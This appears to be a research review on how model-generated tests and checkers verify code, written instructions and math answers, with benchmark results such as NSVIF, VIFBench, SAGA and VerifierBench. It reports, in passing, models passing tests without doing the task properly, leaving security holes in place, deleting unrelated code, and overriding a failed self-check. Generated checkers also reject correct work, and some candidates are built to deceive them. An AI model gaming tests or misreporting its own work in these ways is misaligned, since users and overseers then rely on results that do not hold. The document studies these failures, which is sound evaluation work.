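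Another approach gives some tests more weight than others. In *ACES* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues remove one test at a time, rank the programs by their results on the remaining tests, and check whether the programs that pass the removed test tend to rank higher. In the first `best_run` example, removing the faulty sixth test leaves the four correct programs at the top with five passes each. The only program that passes the removed test comes last, with two passes, so ACES gives that test no weight. ACES also ignores tests that every program passes, because they don't help rank the programs.

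The stronger version of ACES solved 74.4% of HumanEval Plus problems using programs and tests written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Picking the program that passed the most tests solved 69.5%, and CodeT solved 67.9%. However, ACES depends on the other tests producing a sensible ranking of the programs. In another benchmark, MBPP, none of the methods compared solved more than one of the 14 problems with the least helpful tests.

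*ExeCRE* (2026) reports more encouraging results on shared errors. It estimates the reliability of several model-written programs from how often their outputs agree. This calculation assumes that the programs' errors are independent, so the researchers checked whether the system trusted incorrect programs more often when those programs agreed more strongly. They concluded that the method was robust to the amount of shared error in their data. Every case in that check included at least one correct program, so the result doesn't cover tasks that the model always misreads.

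Agreement can also help remove faulty tests. In the consensus filter mentioned earlier, Taherkhani and colleagues take a program from the group with the highest square-root score and discard every test it fails. If the programs in that group are based on a misreading of the task, though, the filter keeps the wrong tests and discards the right ones. In the second `best_run` example with the extra easy test, it would discard all five tests that expect the right answer for negative numbers.

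Information from outside the model can break this kind of false agreement. HumanEval's original descriptions include example inputs with their correct outputs, which the CodeT researchers removed for their main experiments. Putting them back barely changed how often code-davinci-002 got a single program right, but it raised CodeT's result from 65.8% to 74.8%. Part of that gain may be artificial, because the model could copy the examples into its tests, and some of those examples may also be in the benchmark's tests. Menet and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model revised its programs over ten rounds using test results. On BigCodeBench problems, the model ended up about 31 points worse with its own tests than with the benchmark's. On LeetCode problems, whose descriptions usually include examples, the gap was close to zero.

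## How are written instructions turned into checks that run?

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and looks at the output. A paragraph has no inputs to vary, so a checker for text has to examine the text itself. Suppose a user wants a notice about a new library, with at most 30 words, the word "free" and a positive tone. A model writes this candidate:

The new library opens on Monday, and everyone is welcome! It has bright reading rooms and books, films and games for the whole family. Borrowing is free.

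The notice is cheerful and says that borrowing is free, but it has 33 words. A reader who didn't count them would probably accept it.

### From an instruction to a verdict

NSVIF, the text-checking system, first asks a model to list the *constraints*, the separate requirements in the instruction. Here there are three, and all must hold. The model records this relation for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

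The model then sorts the constraints into two types. Su and colleagues call a constraint *logic* if code can check it and *semantic* if checking it requires a judgement about meaning. They instruct the model to count a constraint as logic only if simple Python can check it easily, and to treat doubtful cases as semantic. The word limit and the keyword are logic constraints, and the tone is a semantic one.

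For each logic constraint, the model writes a plan and then a complete program. The program for the word limit might look like this, with the whole notice between the quotation marks:

```python
def short_enough(text):
    return len(text.split()) <= 30

notice = "The new library opens on Monday! ..."
print("sat" if short_enough(notice) else "unsat")
```

The program splits the notice at its spaces, counts 33 pieces and prints "unsat", short for "unsatisfied". A similar program searches for "free" and prints "sat". For the tone, the model writes a narrow question for a neural judge, such as "Is the tone of this notice positive? Answer YES or NO." The judge has only the tone to assess, since a program counts the words.

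If a program crashes, the model tries to repair it, up to three times by default. If every attempt fails, NSVIF uses a neural judge to check that constraint instead.

Finally, the model writes a Z3 program that combines the results:

```python
from z3 import Bools, Solver

short, keyword, positive = Bools("short keyword positive")
solver = Solver()
solver.add(short == True, keyword == True, positive == True)   # required
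solver.add(short == False, keyword == True, positive == True)  # found
print(solver.check())
```

The solver prints "unsat" because `short` can't be both true and false. NSVIF therefore rejects the notice and reports which constraint failed.

Z3 adds little here, since one line of ordinary Python could test whether all three results are true. A solver would be more useful for an instruction with alternatives, such as "write in English or French". But Su and colleagues tell the model to begin by declaring every constraint true, as in the program above. If the model lists English and French as separate constraints and declares both true, NSVIF will reject an English text because it fails the French check. The model can avoid this by treating the choice of language as a single constraint.

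### How well did it work?

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, VIFBench, to test the system. It has 820 cases, each with an instruction, a text and a label. Each instruction combines two to ten constraints, one of which is always a topic. The others set a tone, a word count, headings, or required or forbidden keywords, or require the text to start and end with the same word. The text meets all the constraints in 391 cases and breaks at least one in the other 429.

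With GPT-4.1, NSVIF had an *F1 score* of 94.8%, compared with 69.1% for a plain neural judge that was given two worked examples and returned only a verdict. The F1 score, the main measure in this comparison, is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate.

The judge's score overstates how well it performed. A checker that passed every text would score 64.6% on this benchmark, and the judge came close to doing that, passing 347 of the 429 incorrect texts. NSVIF passed 23 of them. But NSVIF also rejected more correct texts, 18 compared with the judge's 2.

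The same researchers also tested better judges and a version of NSVIF in which the model assessed every constraint itself instead of writing code to check it. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1. The true positive and true negative rates follow from the error counts.

| Method | True positive rate | True negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 99.5% | 19.1% | 69.1% |
| Judge with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 55.8% | 90.4% | 67.1% |
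| Judge that plays three debating roles | 84.7% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| NSVIF without code checks | 87.5% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| Full NSVIF | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |

More than half of the improvement over the plain judge came without code checks. Splitting the instruction into constraints and combining the results in Z3 raised F1 from 69.1% to 84.0%. The full system, with code checks, reached 94.8%.

This comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. The plain judge wrote about seven tokens (words or parts of words) per case, which left it no room to reason, so some of the first gain may come from letting the model write more. Some of the second gain may come from the full system handling the constraints separately, since the version without code checks handled them all in one request.

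Still, the transcripts show why code helps. In one case, the judge with the step-by-step prompt had to decide whether a text about project management had between 520 and 540 words. It first counted 720, then recounted to check for a mistake and got 653. Splitting the text at its spaces gives about 536 words, which is within the range, so the judge was wrong to reject it. The text's first sentence has 15 words, but the judge counted 17 the first time and 20 the second.

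The gain was similar with two other models. NSVIF scored 94.8% with Qwen3-Max and 93.2% with DeepSeek V3.1, while plain judges using the same models scored 71.6% and 71.2%. The gap was only 7 points with DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers: NSVIF scored 83.9% and the plain judge 76.9%. The R1 judge was the best of the plain judges, and R1 also made NSVIF too strict about semantic constraints.

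NSVIF was expensive to run. With GPT-4.1 it read about 159,000 tokens per case, roughly 160 times as many as the plain judge.

Su and colleagues also used the verdicts to correct texts. They chose nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow and had it revise its answers. When NSVIF's feedback identified the broken constraint, GPT-4.1 satisfied all nine instructions in fewer than five rounds. When the feedback showed only that the text had failed, three instructions remained unsatisfied after 15 rounds. Nine cases are too few to measure the benefit, but the result is plausible, since "33 words, limit 30" is easier to act on than "unsat".

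### Where the errors came from

Su and colleagues had the model copy the candidate text into each checking program, and all 23 false acceptances occurred because GPT-4.1 changed the text as it copied it. With the library notice, it might leave out "with your whole family". The program would then count 29 words and correctly report that the shortened notice was within the limit.

The same thing caused one of the 18 false rejections. In 12 others, the model misjudged a semantic constraint. In four, the model couldn't produce a working program and the fallback judge was wrong. In the last one, the model added a constraint that wasn't in the instruction.

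The copying errors should be easy to prevent. If the program read the text from a file, the model would not have to retype it, which would remove the cause of 24 of the 41 errors. The semantic errors are harder to fix because they depend on how accurately the model interprets the text.

A weaker model failed much earlier in the process. With GPT-4o mini, NSVIF's F1 score was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the plain judge. The model found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions, but it put at least one in the wrong category in 508. It often treated the topic as a logic constraint and then wrote a keyword check for it. For a text about technology in education, such a check might look for the word "education" and fail a good article about tablets in schools that never used it.

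F1 exaggerates the judge's advantage here, though. The GPT-4o mini judge passed about 96% of the correct texts, but also about 84% of the incorrect ones. NSVIF passed only about a quarter of the correct texts and about 7% of the incorrect ones. NSVIF gave the right verdict in 60.4% of cases and the judge in 54.1%, so neither would be much use in practice.

VIFBench also favours checkers that use code. Su and colleagues produced the incorrect texts by removing one logic constraint from the instruction before giving it to GPT-4.1. They used Python programs to confirm which logic constraints each text met. The faults in the incorrect texts are therefore mostly ones that Python can find, and a checker that ignored tone could still catch most of these texts. The researchers examined only a tenth of the texts for the semantic constraints.

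All the cases are English writing tasks assembled from templates, and their instructions are unusually exact. For example, they define a title as a line that starts with one # sign and exclude such lines from the word count. The results show that code is good at checking precise requirements, but few users write this precisely, so they are weaker evidence of how NSVIF would handle ordinary requests.

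### Which requirements can code check?

A simple search for "free" also matches "carefree" and "freezing". VIFBench avoids this problem by asking for "string inclusion", which makes any occurrence of the letters count. But the user who wanted a library notice probably meant the whole word, so a checker that accepted "carefree" would produce a false acceptance.

Many requirements also combine a part that code can check with one that it can't. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for neural judges, includes a request for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". Python can find an "e", but judging whether the sentences are grammatical requires knowledge of the language. The benchmark sorts constraints into eight types, and annotators can assign more than one type to a constraint. NSVIF has to put each constraint into one of two groups, so it works best if the model separates the two parts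 of a mixed requirement first.

*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule to prepare training data. Code checked the "hard" constraints, which were length, format and keywords, and a neural judge checked everything else. The dataset has about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the programs for the hard constraints. The researchers inspected the programs by hand and found almost no errors, which they attributed to the programs' simplicity.

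Before building the collection, they tested this division of labour. Each checker had to choose the better of two responses to an instruction. The worse response broke either hard or soft constraints. The judge was QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason step by step.

| Checker | Worse response breaks hard constraints | Worse response breaks soft constraints | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
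| Judge only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for hard, judge for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would get half of these choices right, so the low scores probably mean that ties counted as wrong answers. Code was about twice as accurate as the judge on hard constraints but far less accurate on soft ones. The combination was roughly as accurate as the better checker in each column, but it was right only about 61% of the time on hard constraints, where code should have had the advantage.

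Another option is to discard every instruction that code can't check. AutoIF, an earlier system for producing training data, does this (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *Self-play with Execution Feedback*). A model writes an instruction, such as "keep your response under 20 characters", along with several checking functions and several test cases. AutoIF keeps a function only if it returns the expected result on more than half of the test cases, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions get it right.

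The model then writes down the instruction that each remaining function seems to check. A second model compares this instruction with the original, and AutoIF discards the pair if the two contradict each other. This can expose a function that checks for at least 20 characters instead of fewer than 20. But as with the programs and tests in CodeT, agreement can't expose a mistake that most of the functions and test cases share. To avoid relying on agreement alone, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka start from outputs that already have correct labels and search for a small set of Python checks that reproduces those labels.

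Leaving out semantic constraints makes checking easier but covers less of what users ask for. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for focusing on constraints that code can verify and on instructions in which every constraint must hold. It covers a wider range of constraints, some of which people also find hard to judge. Human evaluators had an F1 score of 92.3% at identifying constraints that a response had followed, but only 74.4% at identifying those it had broken. A checker for tone or style therefore has a less certain standard to meet than one that counts words.

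The plain judge on VIFBench erred on the side of acceptance, but not all neural judges do. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7, by asking them about one constraint at a time. All of them were better at detecting violations than at confirming that a response followed the constraint. However, these violations may have been easier to see than those in VIFBench, because the models that wrote the violating responses were told to break the constraint. In VIFBench, a text could fail by being a few words too long.

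### Checking the answer to a mathematical problem

Mathematics seems ideal for code-based checking because many answers are easier to check than to find. Suppose a book costs $19.50 after a 25% discount, and a model gives $26 as the original price. A program can take 25% off $26 and confirm that the result is $19.50, without working backwards from the sale price.

In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 check its answers by running Python. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest positive whole number *x* for which 100,000,000/*x*⁴ is less than 1. It first answered 100, but substituting 100 gave exactly 1, so the check failed. It then tried 101, which passed and was correct.

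On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model solved 69.7% without a separate check. Asking it to check its answers in words barely changed this, at 69.3%, while asking it to check them with code raised it to 73.5%. In one problem, the model had to add up 4*n*³ + 6*n*² + 4*n* + 1 for every whole number *n* from 8 to 23, and it answered 302,064. In its written check, it wrote that it couldn't do the sum without a calculator or a programming language, but that the method looked right, and it accepted the answer. A one-line program would have given the correct total, 327,680.

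When a code check accepted an answer, the answer was correct 95.9% of the time. However, the checks accepted only 79.1% of the correct answers that received a definite verdict. The benefit varied by subject, from 8.4 percentage points in number theory to 0.2 in prealgebra, where the model already solved 86.3% of the problems. Geometry gained only 0.6 points, although the model started much lower, at 53.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be because geometry problems often require a diagram.

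The model could also keep an answer that failed its own check. In one problem it calculated an angle of 60 degrees, although the right answer was 120. The check returned "False", but the model treated the check as faulty and kept its answer.

Zhou and colleagues also used the verdicts to weight votes. An answer counted as 1 vote if the check accepted it, 0.5 if the result was uncertain and 0.2 if the check rejected it. In one example, six attempts gave the same wrong answer and four gave the right one. The checks rejected four of the wrong attempts and none of the right ones, so the right answer won by 3.5 to 2.3. With 16 attempts per problem, ordinary voting solved 79.9% of the MATH problems. Adding code checks raised this to 83.5% and weighting the votes raised it to 84.3%, so most of the gain came from the corrections that the checks prompted.

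*ProgCo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks more directly at what execution adds. A model writes a checking program before it receives the answer, then simulates the interpreter by working through the program line by line. The program can therefore include steps that Python couldn't run, such as a call to an undefined function named `is_structured_as_letter`.

In a second version, the model could run difficult calculations in real Python. With GPT-4o, this raised the share of instructions followed on IFEval, a benchmark of requirements that code can check, from 87.8% to 91.3%. On MATH, it raised accuracy only from 80.0% to 81.2%. Real execution was most useful for tasks such as counting words. Mathematical errors often lie in the reasoning, which running the calculations in Python does not check.

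An answer can also pass a correct check and still be incomplete. The equation (*x*² − 4)(*x* + 1) = 0 has the solutions 2, −2 and −1. If a model gives only 2 and −1, both will pass a check that substitutes them into the equation. Similarly, the check on *x* = 101 confirmed that 101 satisfied the inequality, but it didn't show that 101 was the smallest solution, because 102 would have passed too.

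In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap by checking the solution as well as the final answer. A model turns the solution into a series of claims and adds any others that the problem requires, such as "these are all the solutions of *x*² = 4". It checks them in order, using Python, Z3 or the algebra library SymPy when a calculation is needed. It stops at the first false claim and reworks the solution from there.

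They tested the method on 170 competition problems with four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On average, 42.2% of the models' first answers were right. Checking the final answer with a version of ProgCo that ran real Python raised this to 49.4%, while repeatedly asking the model to criticise and revise its work in words raised it to 50.3%. Checking the claims one by one raised it to 63.8%; it corrected 152 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong.

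Some of that gain may come from extra computing. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the claim-by-claim method used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 36,000 for the revision method. Zou and colleagues prove that an answer is correct and complete if the claims cover everything the problem requires and every check is reliable. But a model writes the claims, and it may leave one out. For example, if no claim covers whether *x*² = 4 has a second solution, the programs won't check for −2.

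## Which errors do generated tests catch and miss?

A test reveals an error only if its input triggers the error and its assertion checks the part of the result that is wrong. The first sorting test had a suitable input but didn't check the original list. The error in `best_run` is hard to trigger because it appears only when every number in the list is negative, which is uncommon.

### Errors that tests usually catch

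Some faults leave a definite trace that a short program can look for.

| Error | Example | How a test finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A function divides by zero when given an empty list | It calls the function with an empty list |
| Wrong value on a tested input | `best_run([-3, -1, -2])` returns 0 | It compares the output with -1 |
| Broken format | A date reads "5 December 2026" instead of "2026-12-05" | It compares the text with a pattern |
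| Miscount | A notice with a 30-word limit has 33 words | It counts the words |
| Wrong final state | An agent says it cancelled a booking that is still active | It looks up the booking in the database |

The last kind of check is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

A project's existing tests can also catch damage to features that used to work. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, asked three models to fix bugs and add small features in open-source C programs. One task was to make packcc, a parser generator, recognise an escaped backslash. GPT-4o also deleted three unrelated branches that handled other special characters, and the project's tests failed. On another task, GPT-4o called a function that didn't exist, `hashtable_size`, and the compiler caught the error without a test.

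### Errors that tests often miss

The simplest gap is an untested input. Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program through a setting that must be text. The developers' test used the password "secret". *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 code changes proposed by AI agents that passed this test but would fail if the password were a number, because they never converted it to text.

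Generated tests tend to leave out certain kinds of input. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions. When a function took a true-or-false value, the working tests covered each option about 93% of the time. They included an empty list or text in only 38.8% of the relevant cases, a missing value (`null`) in 34.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. The tests were even weaker on error handling. When the researchers removed the code that a function runs after catching an error, a test failed only about 10% of the time.

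GPT-5.4 tried `null` in 66% of cases when it wrote a plan first, compared with 33% when it wrote tests directly. Telling it which planted faults its tests had missed raised this only to 69%. These figures may make the tests look worse than they were, because the researchers expected a `null` test for every parameter that could technically hold one, even if the function wasn't meant to accept it. Their tool also couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs.

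Tests also miss unwritten requirements. A bug report rarely says that the fix should follow the project's conventions. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests. METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half, even after adjusting for their accepting only 68% of the human-written patches that had been merged. Some objections concerned style and conventions. Others were that the patch broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem, so the tests had missed ordinary faults too. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

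For some qualities, code can check only a rough substitute. A checker for readable writing might measure sentence length, but a page of short nonsense sentences would pass. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) describes security tests with the same weakness. Many searched the patched file for a keyword or an error message, so a patch could pass by adding a comment without closing the security hole. The researchers replaced them with tests that attack the running program from outside.

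A change can also have effects outside the function being tested. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives the example of Django's `escape`, which makes special characters safe to display on a web page. A complete fix also had to account for `urlize`, which turns web addresses into links. The developers' test checked only the output of `escape`, so a patch that neglected `urlize` passed. Comparing return values also can't reveal side effects that leave those values unchanged, such as memory leaks. In one of Chong and colleagues' tasks, a program failed to release memory in two places, and GPT-4o fixed only one.

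Speed, security and concurrency usually need tests designed for them. The program `slow_best_run`, for example, passes any correct test on short lists but would take far too long on a list of 100,000 numbers.

Security faults often appear only when the input is hostile. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that built a system command from a user's text, which lets an attacker insert their own command. An AI agent limited the text's length but kept the dangerous call, and the patch passed because the tests used only harmless text. In 1,030 runs with GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 cases of insecure code that had passed the available checks.

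Stronger models make such mistakes too. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), Kimi 2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble fragments of network messages. All three passed every public test, yet 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded. The model's instructions included a rule about overlapping fragments, but none of the programs checked for overlap. A system optimised against tests can pass them without doing the task properly. When MiniMax 2.5 could use test results to revise a web program, the program passed all its functional tests, but the share of successful attacks rose from 25% to 42%.

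One remedy is to write a separate security test. The system in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) writes one test of ordinary behaviour, such as whether the message "Hello, World!" appears in a log in the right format, and then another that tries to exploit a known type of weakness. Coding agents may not write security tests unprompted. In the failures that *DualGauge* (2025) examined, agents used their own tests to fix problems such as missing imports and servers that wouldn't start, but left the security faults in place.

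Concurrency faults depend on timing. Suppose two people each withdraw $10 at the same moment from an account holding $100. If both withdrawals read the balance before either updates it, each writes $90, and the account has $10 too much. A test that makes one withdrawal at a time will always pass, and one that makes two at once will usually pass as well, because it fails only if both reads happen before either update.

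### Why is passing many tests weak evidence about rare faults?

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a share *q* of all inputs, and a tester chooses *n* inputs at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − *q*. If the choices are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that every test passes is:

**(1 − *q*)ⁿ**

The table shows this chance for 100 tests and the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

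| Share of inputs that fail (*q*) | Chance that 100 tests all pass | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

For small *q*, the number of tests needed is roughly 3/*q*, so a fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests to find.

By the same formula, a program that fails on 3% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random tests. A tester who sees 100 passes can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3%, but it could easily be 1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 wrong answers.

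The value of *q* depends on how the tester chooses inputs. Suppose the tester gives `best_run` random lists of ten numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Only one list in 1,024 will be entirely negative and expose the fault, so 100 tests will miss it about 91% of the time. With lists of one number, half the tests will expose it. A tester who thinks to try an all-negative list needs only one test.

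Boundary inputs, such as an empty list, zero or the largest value allowed, often work better than random ones for this reason. Programmers tend to make mistakes where a program has to start behaving differently, so a test there is more likely to fail if the program is wrong. Unfortunately, Shi and colleagues found that models left out several of these inputs.

Correlated inputs work worse. If a model writes a generator that produces only positive numbers, a thousand tests of `best_run` will miss the fault just as one would. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, a NeurIPS conference paper by a different group from the one that trained CodeRM-8B, use a formula from survey sampling to estimate the effect. If ρ is the average correlation between one test exposing a fault and another exposing it, then *n* tests are worth about as much as this many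 independent ones:

***n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)**

Even a small correlation matters. If each test has a 1% chance of exposing the fault and ρ is 0.01, then 100 tests are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and the chance of missing the fault is about 60%, up from 37% for 100 independent tests. No number of tests is equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 100 here, so the chance of missing the fault never falls below about 37%. The formula is an approximation, but Ma and colleagues saw the same levelling off in practice. As they added random tests, the share of incorrect programs caught plateaued well below 100%.

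### How many wrong programs get through?

Ma and colleagues also compared ways of generating tests. They used 270 recent programming-contest problems, with an average of 41 incorrect programs per problem that people had submitted. Their *detection rate* (the true negative rate) is the share of incorrect programs that fail at least one test. Their *verifier accuracy* is the share of problems for which the tests reject every incorrect program. The table shows the results with up to 50 tests per problem, using the model DeepSeek V3.

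| How the tests were made | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote inputs and expected results (TestChain) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| A system altered existing inputs (EvalPlus) | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Model-written code produced random inputs | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| The model studied people's correct and incorrect programs first (SAGA) | 90.6% | 32.6% |

All of these tests were machine-generated, but in every row except the first, a trusted program supplied the expected results. SAGA, the researchers' own method, did best, but it still accepted at least one incorrect program on two-thirds of the problems. Its misses must have been concentrated on certain problems, because if they had been spread evenly, it would have rejected all 41 programs on only about 2% of problems rather than a third.

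Weak tests can make models seem better at programming than they are. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, which uses models to help generate its tests, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests. LeetCode's tests exposed errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

Tests can also have a high detection rate and still miss rare faults. If 90 of 100 incorrect programs share an obvious bug, tests that catch only that bug will score 90%. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, tried to remove this effect. They recorded each incorrect program's results on every trusted test as a row of ones (failures) and zeros (passes). They then selected programs whose rows overlapped as little as possible and could not be built by combining the others.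 This left 9,347 programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions. The best combination of model and method, which used Claude 4, rejected only about 60% of the selected programs. More recent models probably write more thorough tests than those in either study.

Tests written by people have gaps too. The 212 tasks in Chong and colleagues' April 2026 study were real changes from eight projects, usually only a few lines long, and the projects' own developers had written the tests. The researchers could run tests on GPT-4o's code for 143 tasks, and it passed on 124 (87%). Two doctoral students then inspected the code for all 212 tasks, tracing what it did with inputs that should trigger the bug or use the new feature. They judged only 69 of the 212 changes (33%) correct.

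The study doesn't report how many of the passing changes were wrong, but comparing the test and inspection counts for each project shows that at least 56% were. The gap between the counts was widest for FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video. All 56 of the GPT-4o changes tested on FFmpeg passed, but the inspectors judged only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg changes correct.

Chong and colleagues explain that developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The old tests passed while the bug was there, so they also pass if a model changes nothing, as GPT-4o did on 15 tasks. GPT-4o's low accuracy added to the problem, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong changes that the tests could miss.

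SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, includes tests that developers wrote for each fix. Yu and colleagues examined 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. They had a model write more tests, first for parts of the code that the fix affected and then to catch plausible patches that a model had deliberately made wrong. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (20%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

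Some of those 2,184 patches may have been correct. Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended on details of the reference solution, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Still, weak tests have also been found in SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software engineers judged weak tests to be the most common problem in 9.4% of its tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%.

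### What do line coverage and mutation scores reveal?

Developers often judge a set of tests by its *line coverage*, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. This can show that no test reaches part of a program. It can't show that the tests check what the lines do. For example, this test runs every line of the faulty `best_run`:

```python
assert best_run([2, -5, 4, -1, 3]) == 6
```

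Line coverage is therefore 100%, but the test misses the fault. Coverage would still be 100% if the test called the function without checking its output.

*Mutation testing* is more demanding. A tool makes small changes to the program and runs the tests on each altered version. The *mutation score* is the share of these changes that make at least one test fail. If the tool changes the plus sign in `best_run` to a minus, the function returns 5 for the list above and the test fails. But if it changes the starting total from 0 to 1, the function still returns 6 and the test passes. A developer might then add a test that expects 2 for the list [2], because the altered version returns 3.

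Coverage and mutation score can differ widely. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports some test sets with 100% coverage and a mutation score of only 4%. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), 49% of the tests that caught a planted fault no other test had caught added no line coverage, so a developer who kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded them.

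A mutation score also depends on which faults the tool plants. Shi and colleagues found that PIT, a standard tool for Java, altered only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error. Tests could therefore get a high score from PIT without checking whether the program raises errors when it should.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) compares coverage and mutation scores with the ability to find real bugs. The researchers had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a corrected version. They counted a bug as found if at least one test passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

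When the models wrote their tests from the corrected code, those with higher mutation scores also tended to find more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was the same for *branch coverage*, the share of possible outcomes at the code's decision points that the tests try, but only 0.62 for statement coverage, which is close to line coverage. These figures come from just 13 data points, including two each for the two models that ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Among sets of tests from the same model, coverage and mutation scores correlated only weakly with the number of bugs found. The measures may therefore help someone choose a model, but they are of little use for deciding which of that model's tests to trust.

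When the models wrote their tests from the buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to finding the bug, even across models. Mutation scores were no use because mutation testing requires tests that pass on the unaltered program, in this case the buggy code, so a developer would first have to remove any test that reveals the bug.

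## Why do generated checkers reject correct work?

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a restaurant booking. One agent cancels it at once, another reads the cancellation policy first, and a third leaves out an optional argument because the default is already right. All three have done what the customer asked. A checker has to accept all of these routes, although an agent needs to find only one.

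Most checkers pass a candidate only if it meets every condition, so a single condition that the task doesn't require can cause them to reject correct work. Adding such a condition never lowers the true negative rate, because it can only add rejections, and rejecting an incorrect candidate counts as a success even when the reason is wrong. A checker can therefore look thorough while rejecting correct work.

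### How often does it happen?

In October 2026, Yin and colleagues measured both kinds of error with VerifierBench, their benchmark of checkers for agent tasks. Of its 222 tasks, 95 concern tool calls, 47 concern code changes, and 80 concern an agent's actions or the resulting state, such as a changed order.

For each task, a model receives the same instructions and environment as an agent solving it, and writes one checker. The researchers then run that checker on candidates the model hasn't seen. Across all tasks, there are 1,566 correct candidates and 3,427 incorrect ones, for a total of 4,993. The correct ones include a reference solution for each task, 840 versions that differ only in details such as formatting, and 504 that use another method.

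Each model's score is its true positive rate (TPR) plus its true negative rate (TNR), minus 100. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. Yin and colleagues ran 19 models in the same *harness*, the software that runs a model as an agent and handles its tool calls. The table shows some of the results, with scores calculated from unrounded rates.

| Model | TPR | TNR | Score |
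|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models were worse at accepting correct candidates (TPRs of 21.1% to 70.2%) than at rejecting incorrect ones (TNRs of 79.2% to 96.3%). They wrongly accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of candidates built to deceive a checker.

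GPT-6 Astra had the best score in the common harness. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score overall, 66.2, in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, with a TPR of 75.8% and a TNR of 90.4%. But models didn't always do better in their own company's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.9 in the common harness and 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. Each model wrote only one checker per task in each harness, so small differences in score may be due to chance. Newer models have come out since the study.

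The type of task made a large difference. These are the averages for the 19 models:

| What the checker examines | Mean TPR | Mean TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Code changes | 40.2% | 90.6% |
| Actions or final states | 27.7% | 85.2% |

On tool calls, eight of the models had a higher TPR than TNR. On actions and final states, every model's checkers accepted fewer than half of the correct candidates. When a checker did not accept a correct candidate, it sometimes crashed or timed out, but for every model it usually returned an explicit FAIL verdict.

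Unusual solutions explain only some of the rejections. GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 57% of the candidates that used a different method from the reference solution, but they also accepted only 69% of the reference solutions themselves.

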